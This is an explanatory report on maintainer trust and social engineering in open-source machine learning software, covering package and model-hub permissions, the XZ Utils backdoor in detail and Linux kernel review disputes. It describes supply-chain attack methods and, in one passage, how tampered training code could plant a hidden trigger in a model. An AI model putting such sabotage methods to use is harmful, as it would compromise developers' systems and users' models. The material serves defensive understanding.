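# Maintainer trust and social engineering in open-source machine learning software

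## Who can change the software that trains and runs AI models

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. AI developers depend on it at nearly every stage. They train models with open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which handles the arithmetic of neural networks, and they often use an open-source serving stack to run the trained model and answer users' requests. Many start from a model that someone else trained, downloading its weights (the numbers that training produces) from a public website. Other industries also rely on open-source software heavily. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, cite audits of 1,000 commercial projects in which 96% contained open-source components, which made up 74% of the code.

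Anyone can propose a change to this software, but far fewer people can put one into the copy that others install. A company that installs it relies on those people, who are mostly strangers, and on how well they protect their passwords. This reliance fits the definition of trust that Albrecht and Reitmann take from organizational research, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the other party. A high download count is good evidence that many people trust a package, but rather weak evidence that its maintainers are trustworthy.

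### From a proposed change to an installed package

The code in an ordinary PyTorch installation starts with a contributor, perhaps months before the installation. A contributor is anyone who proposes a change to a project, whether or not they have any standing in it. The contributor may be a chip company's engineer, a student, or someone who uses a pseudonym. It may also be a code agent, an AI system that writes code and can open pull requests, with or without close human direction. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can read and discuss before it becomes part of the project.

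Projects rarely ask for a contributor's legal name. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user, supports anonymous and pseudonymous contributions on the grounds that open-source projects care much less about legal names than about an account's history and behavior over time. This norm has let many people contribute, but it also lets a patient attacker build up an account history that looks trustworthy.

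A maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes or publish releases for a project, then decides whether to merge the change, which means accepting it into the project's main code. PyTorch describes its governance as a hierarchy in which module maintainers each direct one part of the code, core maintainers oversee them, and a lead core maintainer makes any remaining decisions. Few people hold each post. In the list that PyTorch (2019) publishes, last updated in April 2026, the build and testing machinery has five current maintainers, while linear algebra and multiprocessing have one each.

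At this step, users trust the maintainer to read the change, understand it and reject it if something is wrong. This is difficult because a careless bug and a planted one can look the same. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an industry meeting of 18 practitioners, where participants said they could infer the intent behind a commit (a recorded change to the code) only from its outcome. One participant thought a contributor's commits over time revealed more than any single commit.

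After code is merged, users install it as a release artifact, a packaged file that may differ from the source code that was reviewed. Continuous integration (CI) machines produce this file. They automatically build and test proposed changes, and often publish releases. Differences can be harmless, since building involves compiling code and bundling other files with it, but they can also hide an attack. In XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, the attacker altered the build scripts to insert a backdoor, hidden code that gives its author access or control, into the compiled artifact. "Build scripts is where everyone has blind spots," one of the practitioners told Lin and colleagues.

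Testing a change means running it, so a continuous integration (CI) machine may run a stranger's code before any maintainer has accepted it. If the same machine holds the credentials for publishing releases, the stranger's code may be able to reach them. Projects can require approval before a newcomer's code runs, or keep test machines separate from release machines, but someone has to configure these protections correctly. SLSA's guiding principles describe configurations meant to leave only one official route from source to release as "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

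To prepare a new version of PyTorch, a release engineer splits off a copy of the main code so that one team can stabilize it while others keep working on the original. The team produces a series of release candidates and promotes the final one to stable. According to the instructions for PyTorch's release scripts, a person who runs them for real needs access to the project's Amazon cloud account, permission to upload to its channel on the conda packaging system, and access to its repositories on the Python Package Index (PyPI). By default the scripts only do a dry run, which guards against an honest engineer's mistake but not against someone who has obtained the credentials.

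PyPI, a public index of installable packages, has its own roles, which need not match those in a project's source code repository. According to PyPI's *Roles and entities in an organization account*, a "Maintainer" can upload releases for a project, and an "Owner" can manage the project and its collaborators. Someone can therefore be able to publish a package without being able to merge code into its repository, or the reverse. An Owner's account is more valuable to steal because a thief could use it to give other accounts access.

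Many projects no longer have a person upload releases. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project registers a particular CI workflow in advance. When that workflow proves its identity, PyPI issues an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes, as *Internals and Technical Details* explains, so there is no long-lived password to steal. Whoever can edit or start the workflow now has the power to publish, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns projects to keep limiting who can trigger it.

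The same system can produce a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and build system produced a release. Users can use it to detect whether somebody altered a package after the build or whether new releases have started coming from a different publisher. PyPI cautions that an attestation shows where a package came from, not whether that source deserves trust. This caution is warranted because in October 2026 the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to AI models, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, according to LiteLLM.

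Reproducible builds offer a different check. They produce an identical file whoever runs them, so others can check a release against its source. If an independent rebuild yields a different file, something interfered with one of the builds. According to SLSA, this does not address threats in the source code itself. If a maintainer has merged a backdoor, every untampered rebuild will contain it.

When a user installs PyTorch on a training or serving machine, the installer also fetches its dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. Each dependency has its own maintainers, build machines and passwords. SLSA's examples include the event-stream case, in which an attacker who controlled an innocuous-looking dependency published a malicious version with no corresponding change to its source code. The user who installed the main package had probably never heard of the dependency. An installed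 package and its dependencies normally all run with the user's permissions.

### From an uploaded model to a running machine

A model hub is a site where users upload and download model weights and datasets. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The uploader acts as contributor, maintainer and publisher, and nobody has to merge an upload before the public can download it.

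An organization's account can divide authority more finely among its members. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* sets out four roles within a resource group. A member with "read" access can only view repositories, while a "contributor" can create repositories and modify only those. A member with "write" access can create repositories and delete or rename any repository in the group, and an "admin" has further powers. One careless member with "write" access can therefore put every model in the group at risk.

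Who uploads a model matters more when the model includes code as well as numbers, as it often does. Siddiq and colleagues explain that newer designs contain components, such as unusual attention mechanisms, that a standard configuration file cannot describe, so their creators publish Python code along with the weights. The loading library, which fetches a model and prepares it for use, will run that code if the user has switched on an option to trust it. The code then has the same privileges as any other program the user starts. The study found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing platforms.

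Weights can carry code even without an accompanying program. PyTorch has traditionally saved them in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include arbitrary commands. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that checks every uploaded file and displays the outside functions that a pickle file calls on. The company states that the scanner is not foolproof and that users remain responsible for checking what they load. It also developed safetensors, a simpler, safe format for weights, but this does not protect users who agree to run a program that came with the weights.

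A person who loads a model trusts the uploader with the contents, the hub with the security of the uploader's account, and the loading library's maintainers with the choice of defaults. Siddiq and colleagues describe these parties as relying on one another. Users are reassured by a platform's reputation and by download counts. Platforms rely on uploaders to publish safely, while uploaders expect the platform to handle isolation and verification. They could all assume that someone else has checked the code.

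### Four ways that trust fails

Sabotage is a deliberate change meant to damage, weaken or take control of a system. Saboteurs gain the ability to make such changes in different ways, and a defense that works against one may be useless against another.

A trusted person can turn out to be hostile. In an example from SLSA, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. Review by a second person could have caught the change. Signatures and attestations could not have been expected to catch it, because they confirm that an authorized person acted, and the contractor was authorized. SLSA explicitly does not address producers who intentionally publish malicious software.

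Some hostile insiders start as outsiders and gain access through social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or making decisions they would otherwise refuse. The person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor first earned the maintainer's trust with harmless contributions. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, report a cruder attempt on a popular JavaScript project. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the project, received a series of similar emails under different names, urging it to fix critical vulnerabilities without saying which. The sender or senders wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project before, but the foundation gave them no access.

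The several names in that episode suggest sock puppets, which are false identities used to make one person or agent look like several. They work because a maintainer who hears the same complaint from four accounts may reasonably conclude that four users are unhappy. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam argue that such campaigns exploit maintainers' sense of duty, and advise them to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate. This test will produce false alarms, since many genuine users are rude. But it addresses a real weakness, because many of these projects have one overworked maintainer who welcomes offers of help.

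**An attacker steals an honest maintainer's access.** Attackers used leaked credentials at Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, to replace a file that its customers downloaded directly. In March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, evidence suggested that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account to distribute malicious code. Vetting the maintainer's character would not have prevented such an attack. Siddiq and colleagues note that users are more willing to let a model run its own code when it comes from a source they trust, so a maintainer's good reputation even helps the attacker.

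**An outsider reaches the build machines.** In the standard example, attackers compromised the build platform at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and had it insert malicious behavior during each build. Reviewers would not have found the attack by reading the source code. An independent rebuild has a real chance of exposing this kind of attack if the second builder does not share the first one's weakness. This category overlaps with stolen access, because attackers can use a stolen password to reach a build machine.

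Some attacks succeed because a platform runs or distributes what a stranger uploaded, without anyone betraying a project or losing a password. In one scenario that Siddiq and colleagues describe, an attacker copies a well-known model, adds harmful code and uploads the result from a new account as an improved version. On package indexes, an attacker can upload a malicious package whose name closely resembles that of a popular one. An attacker can also submit a pull request to a project whose CI machine runs newcomers' code with too many permissions. These problems are difficult to fix because the platform is working as its designers intended, and the openness that allows the attacks is also the reason people use the service.

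### What an attacker gains from AI software

The most immediate gain for an attacker who can change this software is credentials. Training and serving machines commonly hold keys to cloud accounts, private datasets and paid AI services, and a gateway such as LiteLLM may hold keys to several AI providers at once. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 included malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely, according to *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), which reported it on the day. With those credentials and tools, an attacker can also use the machines themselves, whose processors are expensive to rent, or move from them to other systems on the same network.

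The weights of an unreleased model may be stored on the same machines. Producing them can account for most of what a company spent on training. Stolen weights also keep their value after the company discovers the theft, because it can't cancel a copied file as it could a key. Large models take time to copy off the machines, so defenders who monitor network traffic have some chance of noticing.

Altered training results are a less familiar danger. Code inside a training library handles the data, the calculations and the saved weights, so a saboteur with access to that code could change any of the three. The change might make a model slightly worse at every task, or teach it to behave normally except when a particular phrase or image appears. Ordinary performance tests would be unlikely to reveal the second kind of change. Removing the malicious package would not repair a model already trained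 with it. The developer would have to work out which training runs had used the package, and perhaps repeat them.

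## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils consists of a file-compression program, xz, and a library, liblzma, that lets other software use the same format. Lasse Collin, a developer in Finland, designed the format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and later maintained the software largely on his own. Linux distributions, which bundle thousands of open-source packages into a complete operating system, adopted it widely. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. AI developers mostly train and serve models on Linux, so they used it too, usually without choosing to.

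Someone using the name Jia Tan began helping Collin with the project in late 2021 and later became its second maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor. The fullest public chronology is *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox. Collin has since gone through Jia Tan's changes one by one. His notes, published on the project's website, Tukaani, correct the chronology in places.

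On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the compression library liblzma offered a way into the login system. Administrators reach remote Linux machines through OpenSSH, which does not itself use liblzma. But these distributions modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other services. The systemd library they add for this loaded liblzma, so compression code ran inside the program that decides who may log in. The backdoor let its owner run any command on such a machine without logging in. Przymus and Durieux (2025) explain in *Wolves in the Repository* that it worked only for someone holding a particular private key.

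### Patches and complaints, October 2021 to June 2022

Jia Tan's first patch (a proposed change sent by email) reached the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 and added a settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address in February 2022. Cox considers these early patches fine even in hindsight. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judge the reviews reasonable, even those of fairly complicated code.

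On 22 April 2022 a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not merged a patch that Jia Tan had sent three days earlier. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a sister project. The question was fair, since Tukaani lists no releases of XZ for Java between March 2021 and July 2024.

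Collin apologized to Ens the same day. He said his resources were too limited and something had to change in the long term. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in the future.

The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited his ability to care for the software. He added that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Six days later, Kumar told him, "Right now you choke your repo." On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, then said that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of the two projects. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they could not commit a waiting patch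 themselves. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

*Closing the Chain* (2025) describes these emails as pressure to make Jia Tan a maintainer, and Cox thinks the pressure worked. It probably had some effect, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the demands for a new maintainer that Cox quotes. Collin also told the list that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, who would need skill, time and a lasting interest in this particular software. Very few people met that description, but Jia Tan had spent months appearing to meet it, and the complaints made it harder for Collin to wait for someone else.

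### From helper to publisher

Collin expanded Jia Tan's authority in small steps over about 15 months, as the chronology by Cox and the notes on Tukaani show.

| Date | Event | What it gave Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joined the project's organization on GitHub, a code-hosting site | No special access yet, but a necessary step toward it |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with a shared one | Incoming bug reports, and a public listing as maintainer |
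| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly (the first clear sign of commit access) | Power to change the main code |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan signed the label that marks version 5.4.2 in the repository | A visible part in releases, though Collin still built the release artifact |
| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan edited the project's settings in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service | The service's bug reports |
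| Later in 2023 | Jia Tan built and signed the artifacts for version 5.4.3 and others | Control over the files that distributions download |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moved the XZ Utils web page to GitHub | Control over the page |

Cox counts version 5.4.2 as Jia Tan's first release, while Przymus and Durieux put the first release in December 2022. Collin's record of who signed each file is better evidence, and it dates the first artifacts built by Jia Tan to after version 5.4.2.

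Most of the work that earned this authority was dull. Przymus and Durieux sorted every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Such changes attract little scrutiny and keep a contributor's name in the record. Jia Tan also announced releases and answered users' questions more often than Collin did. Because the translations covered so many languages, Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation. They think that an attacker with a large language model could now produce this kind of record with less effort. Jia Tan also contributed to other projects. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), which looks for warning signs in contributors' behavior, counts over 500 patches across several projects.

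Collin kept reviewing all this time. His notes on Tukaani record that he fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests and reverted a change he disliked. Jia Tan kept insisting on some additions to the library's programming interface that Collin thought useless but eventually accepted because nothing was technically wrong with them. The additions were harmless, but a maintainer who has to argue at length over every small point has less energy for the next one, and Jia Tan was by then the only other person doing much of the work.

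In June 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed that XZ Utils use a feature that lets a library choose the fastest version of a function as it starts up. Collin reworked the code and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later used this feature to run early enough to replace part of OpenSSH's login check. Two weeks after the merge, Jia Tan turned the feature off in OSS-Fuzz's test builds, saying it conflicted with a memory-checking tool. Cox acknowledges that both changes could have been innocent on their own.

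Collin kept sole access to the main website and the project's older code server, according to *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement under his usual online name. Jia Tan controlled only what was on GitHub. Collin could therefore publish from his own server when GitHub shut the project's repositories after the discovery.

### Why review missed it

Jia Tan made the first commit that prepared for the backdoor in January 2024, according to Collin's notes, and added most of the hidden code on 23 February. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts stored in different places.

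The larger part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data. A compression library needs sample files to test itself on, including deliberately damaged ones. Long before Jia Tan arrived, a note in the same folder explained that people had made many of the files by hand, so there was no better source code for them than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened one would have seen meaningless bytes, as expected. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that no test used the new files. According to Collin's notes, however, the test script picks up every file whose name fits a pattern, so it would have decompressed these too. If so, a reviewer looking for unused test files would not have noticed them.

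The smaller part was a trigger that extracted the hidden code and built it into the library. Jia Tan put the trigger in a build script that was in the release artifact but not in the repository, so the archives that GitHub generates automatically from the repository did not contain it. The extra script did not look strange either, because XZ Utils artifacts normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, including build scripts of this kind. The trigger ran only during package builds for Debian-type or Red Hat-type systems, which Freund thinks was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

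A reviewer who read the whole repository would have found some opaque test files but nothing that ran them. The altered script that did so was only in the release tarball, among many generated scripts. To connect the two, a reviewer had to compare the tarball with an independent build from the repository, a comparison that reproducible builds make routine.

Collin had made such a comparison a few months earlier, after noticing that the artifacts for version 5.4.5, which was not yet official, had the wrong file ownership and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan would not admit this, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin compared the artifact with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered script,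 but the attacker had taken care to leave nothing odd in that release that would prompt one.

A second piece of sabotage was visible in the source code. In late February, Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a build file. This made the build system treat Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access, as unavailable, so xz would run without that protection. The official record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo. The login backdoor did not need this change, and nobody has established its purpose.

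### Five weeks in circulation

Debian added version 5.6.0 to "unstable", its most experimental branch, on 26 February, and to "testing", which feeds the next stable release, on 5 March. Jia Tan also began emailing Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, to get version 5.6.0 into Fedora 40.

By 4 March, testers of Red Hat's distributions were seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes, that pointed to where the backdoor's code started. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that only distracted from the cause. The real fix was in new versions of the two test files, which Jia Tan said were meant to be easier to regenerate. They went into version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

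Meanwhile, the developers of systemd were removing the link the attack depended on. On 29 February, one of them proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, and the project merged the change on 5 March. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested the attacker had seen this coming and hurried. The plan had been mentioned publicly in late January, so the timing fits, but there is no other evidence for Beaumont's suggestion.

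On 25 March Hans Jansen, who had been silent since the previous summer, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Several other unknown people wrote in support. Debian adopted it on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan made the same request to Ubuntu.

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor that same week on a machine running Debian unstable. Over some weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and remote logins that used a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it, because the hidden code searched slowly through the login program's memory for the functions it was meant to replace. Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found the same code in the project's own releases. He warned Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March and the public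 on 29 March. In his report he stressed that he was not a security researcher, and he later credited the many people who had helped.

By then the affected versions had spread through the distributions that adopt new releases quickly. Linux Compatible, a news site, collected advisories from Debian testing, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora. Gentoo and Arch do not connect OpenSSH to systemd, so the backdoor could not reach their login servers. Fedora had shipped the backdoor in Rawhide, its continuously updated development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta.

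No stable release of a major distribution had included the backdoor, but two upcoming releases were close to shipping with it. Fedora 40 was at its last stage before release. Ubuntu 24.04, due in April, had the affected version in its development branch, and companies would run that release for years. Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, delayed the beta by a week and rebuilt every package in it, in case the backdoor had interfered with other software while it was being built. Przymus and Durieux also connect the attack's timing to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, released on 30 April. That connection is weaker, since updates to an existing enterprise version usually keep its older libraries and add only fixes.

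It is unclear whether someone else would have found the backdoor. The Valgrind errors were public and other engineers were looking at them, but the errors had a plausible explanation and an apparent fix. The change to systemd would have closed the route in later distributions, but not in those that shipped the older systemd. A waiting period before adopting new versions would have helped only if somebody had used the time to examine them. Freund's discovery depended on his using an experimental system and looking into a half-second delay.

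Debian returned to an older version within a day, then stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts, and restored Collin's on 2 April. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, points out that nobody knows what the attacker meant to run, because nobody has seen the attacker send a command through the backdoor.

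The attacker might also have reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On 20 March, Collin had sent the kernel's developers a patch that listed Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Cox sees no sign of bad faith by Collin. After the disclosure, Delalande (2024) asked on the same security mailing list for extra scrutiny of the recent kernel patches involving Jia Tan.

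### Who was behind the names

It is well established that whoever controlled Jia Tan's accounts planted the backdoor. Jia Tan signed both malicious artifacts and has not reappeared to deny responsibility. Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into an honest developer's computer, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Jia Tan's identity remains unknown. Jones (2024), the Red Hat engineer whom Jia Tan had been emailing, wrote on the day of the disclosure that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names. The project's list of authors now refers to Jia Tan and "the team behind him". A team is plausible, given how long the effort lasted and how many skills it took, but the public evidence does not rule out one capable person.

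Some investigators looked for clues to Jia Tan's identity in the time zones stored with each commit, but these are weak evidence because they come from the setting on the author's own computer. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 entries with the time zone of China and some of its neighbors, and 14 with zones two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. Colomar suspected that the 14 marked visits to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied that Collin had handled many of them, and the two zones are those of Finland. Two days later Colomar found that the analysis was mistaken because some entries came from Collin's commits, which Jia Tan had reworked in a way that kept Collin's timestamps. Collin also wrote in his notes that he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to put a commit in the other's name.

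Suspicion has fallen mainly on governments. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation fitted the pattern of APT29, a group that many analysts link to Russian foreign intelligence. Others have said only that it needed patience and money. No one has published evidence that connects Jia Tan to any agency. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) writes that the operator "has never been identified".

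Most writers think Kumar and Ens were sock puppets. Within days of the disclosure, Lucas (2024) wrote on a Debian mailing list that Kumar was probably fake and wondered whether Ens was too. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen databases, where most people's addresses eventually turn up. Przymus and Durieux found eight new participants on the XZ mailing list while Jia Tan was gaining trust, six of whom were active only then, but could not find a direct link between these accounts and Jia Tan. *Closing the Chain* calls Kumar and Ens "suspected" sock puppets, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

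Ens is the less clear of the two cases. Cox writes that the addresses did not appear on the list again, but in March 2024, during the week when Jia Tan was repairing the backdoor, Ens asked Collin when the next Java version would come out. The message included measurements of how slowly XZ for Java compressed a large file. A real user might have written it, but so might an attacker who wanted to keep an old identity in use or keep Collin occupied.

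It is not certain that Jia Tan was hostile from the start. The Schneier post quotes an account of a 2021 change by the same username to libarchive, another compression project. The change replaced a function for printing text safely with a less secure one, and nobody objected at the time. This is suggestive, but careless programmers make such changes too. The pressure campaign of 2022 would be better evidence if Kumar and Ens were fake identities, because someone would then have been trying to displace Collin 20 months before the attack. Hans Jansen's role is harder to explain innocently. In June 2023, Jansen, who is otherwise unknown, supplied a feature that the backdoor needed, then returned nine months later to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version. A plan therefore probably existed by mid-2023. Before then, an honest contributor may have sold the account or come under someone's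 control, though few people who have studied the case seem to believe this.

### After the disclosure

Collin finished reviewing Jia Tan's work on 29 May 2024 and released a clean version, 5.6.2, the same day. He found nothing malicious in the earlier artifacts Jia Tan had built, for version 5.2.12 and versions 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Only eight commits belonged to the backdoor. The project considered removing them from the repository's history but decided against it because the files do nothing without the trigger. It did remove the feature Hans Jansen had proposed.

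Copies of the backdoored versions remained online after the clean-up. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 system images on Docker Hub, a public download site, including some from Debian. Debian's developers declined to remove theirs, saying they kept these old development images as a historical record and nobody should run them.

Collin promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and what others could learn from it. In April 2024, Vegard Nossum, who had written a script to detect the backdoor, asked people to stop speculating about time zones and suggested that they wait for Collin's article. Collin had still not finished the article when he last updated his statement, in January 2025.

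Attention to the project rose sharply after the backdoor was disclosed. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who then took part in its discussions or code, only five of whom had been active in the weeks before. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution and a long-term contributor to XZ Utils, became its supporting maintainer. Even so, Tukaani describes the work as "mostly a single-person project" by Lasse Collin.

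## Four disputes over trust in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has far more developers than XZ Utils and several layers of review, but it also depends on personal trust. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel in 1991, decides what enters its main code. He cannot read all the code submitted, so he relies on other maintainers, many of whom he has worked with for years. Between 2021 and 2025, that trust was strained by four public disputes over an experiment on reviewers, sanctions against Russia, a programming language, and a batch of records that looked forged.

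### How a change reaches Torvalds

A contributor usually emails a patch to a public mailing list and to the maintainer of the part of the kernel it affects, such as networking or a family of drivers. A file called MAINTAINERS, stored with the source code, lists these subsystem maintainers. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to a personal copy of the kernel, called a tree, and later asks Torvalds to merge a batch of patches. Kernel developers call this a pull request, although most discussion of individual changes has already happened by email.

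Most merging takes place in a "merge window" of about two weeks at the start of each development cycle. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, nearly 1,000 changes a day then enter the main code. Subsystem maintainers collect and test these changes beforehand and send them to Torvalds in batches. He can look for anything odd in a batch, but at that rate he has to rely largely on his opinion of the maintainer who sent it.

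Torvalds also needs to know that the request came from that maintainer. Maintainers therefore sign their work with PGP, which uses a private key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. In 2011 attackers broke into kernel.org, the site where most maintainers keep their trees. Konstantin Ryabitsev explains in *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* that the site's administrators have since assumed that attackers could compromise any part of it at any time, so users should trust the developers' keys and not the servers. A signed tag, which labels one state of the code, shows that the code Torvalds receives is identical to the code on the maintainer's computer.

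A signature is of little use unless people know whose key made it. Kernel developers sign one another's keys, often after meeting at a conference, so that anyone can follow a chain of signatures from a person they know to one they don't. This makes impersonation difficult as long as developers keep their private keys safe. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the project, offers a free device for storing keys to anyone who is listed in MAINTAINERS or has a kernel.org account. Signing is still partly a matter of custom. When the maintainer of the kernel's cryptography code sent an unsigned request, Torvalds replied that he did not require signed tags for trees on kernel.org but heavily preferred them, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*.

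Torvalds can know who sent the code without knowing whether it is any good. In *Trust and the Linux development model*, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2024), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, describes trust among kernel developers as confidence that "you will be there to fix it when you get it wrong". Kroah-Hartman points out that mistakes are routine. Of 79,662 commits in 2021, developers labeled 13,587, or 17%, as fixes for earlier ones, and the most prolific developers tend to write the most bugs. Because honest mistakes are so common, maintainers have to judge intent by signs other than bugs, such as how the author responds to criticism.

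### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent kernel developers patches that they believed contained security flaws, to find out whether reviewers would notice. They used false names and did not ask permission. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, who wrote the resulting paper, called the patches "hypocrite commits" because each one appeared to fix a small problem.

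The most careful account of the affair is a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers. Kees Cook, a board member who works on kernel security, published it on 5 May 2021. The board found five emails sent under two false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020, a finding Cook (2021) quotes in a later message to the kernel's mailing list.

Four of the five emails were part of the experiment. According to Kroah-Hartman's summary of the report, maintainers rejected one patch at once and soon saw that two others were wrong. They suggested better solutions for both. The sender ignored one of these replies and answered the other with an apology. Maintainers accepted the remaining patch, which turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The project later removed it anyway because it came from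 a false identity. The researchers intended the fifth email as a genuine fix, but they sent it from the same machine under the name James Bond, and the maintainers ignored it.

A draft of the paper appeared in November 2020, and several outside researchers wrote to the conference due to publish it, questioning the study's ethics. The university's ethics board appears to have exempted the study only after the fact, on the grounds that it was not research on humans.

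The dispute grew much bigger in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher, Aditya Pakki, sent a faulty patch for the kernel's network file system. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that two developers questioned the patch within days, and that Kroah-Hartman then accused the university of continuing its experiment. Pakki answered that the patch came from a new program for finding bugs, whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman did not believe him. He told maintainers to reject anything from the university's addresses by default, and prepared to remove 190 earlier commits, with another 68 needing individual attention.

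His suspicion was wrong but reasonable, because the group had deceived the kernel's developers a few months before, and a poor bug-finding program, like a saboteur, produces plausible fixes that don't work. On 22 April the board said that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). A later article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* confirmed that the April patch had come from an experimental tool and that the deception had not resumed.

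The board nevertheless organized a new review of every commit it could connect to the university. In its report, the board thanks 85 developers for helping. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for all 435 commits.

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
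| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Author asked for removal | 1 |

Kroah-Hartman puts the share of incorrect commits at about 20%. The board's counts suggest about 15%, or 64 of the 435. His 20% seems to include every commit not classed as "correct". Almost all of the university's changes were to error-handling code in obscure drivers. Few people test such code, so mistakes can remain for a long time.

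Reviewers stopped all three of the experiment's patches that were really flawed. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the buggy code had reached the main kernel. That is true of the deliberate flaws, but the university's developers had also accidentally got 64 faulty commits past review. A saboteur who wrote equally ordinary mistakes might well have had similar success. Three patches are also a very small sample. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman wrote "We got lucky" after "Our development model works!"

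Reading patches more closely would catch more problems but take more work. One commenter on Edge's article argued that checking a plausible fix takes as much analysis as its author claims to have done. The commenter thought Linux could never have grown as a community project if everyone in the chain had to repeat that work.

In an open letter, which Kroah-Hartman (2021) quoted in his reply, the researchers apologized but defended the deception as necessary, because maintainers who knew about the study would have been watching for the patches. They also said the study had harmed no users. Some readers sympathized. One, commenting on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), noted that an intelligence agency could have sent the same patches without disclosing them, and that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails.

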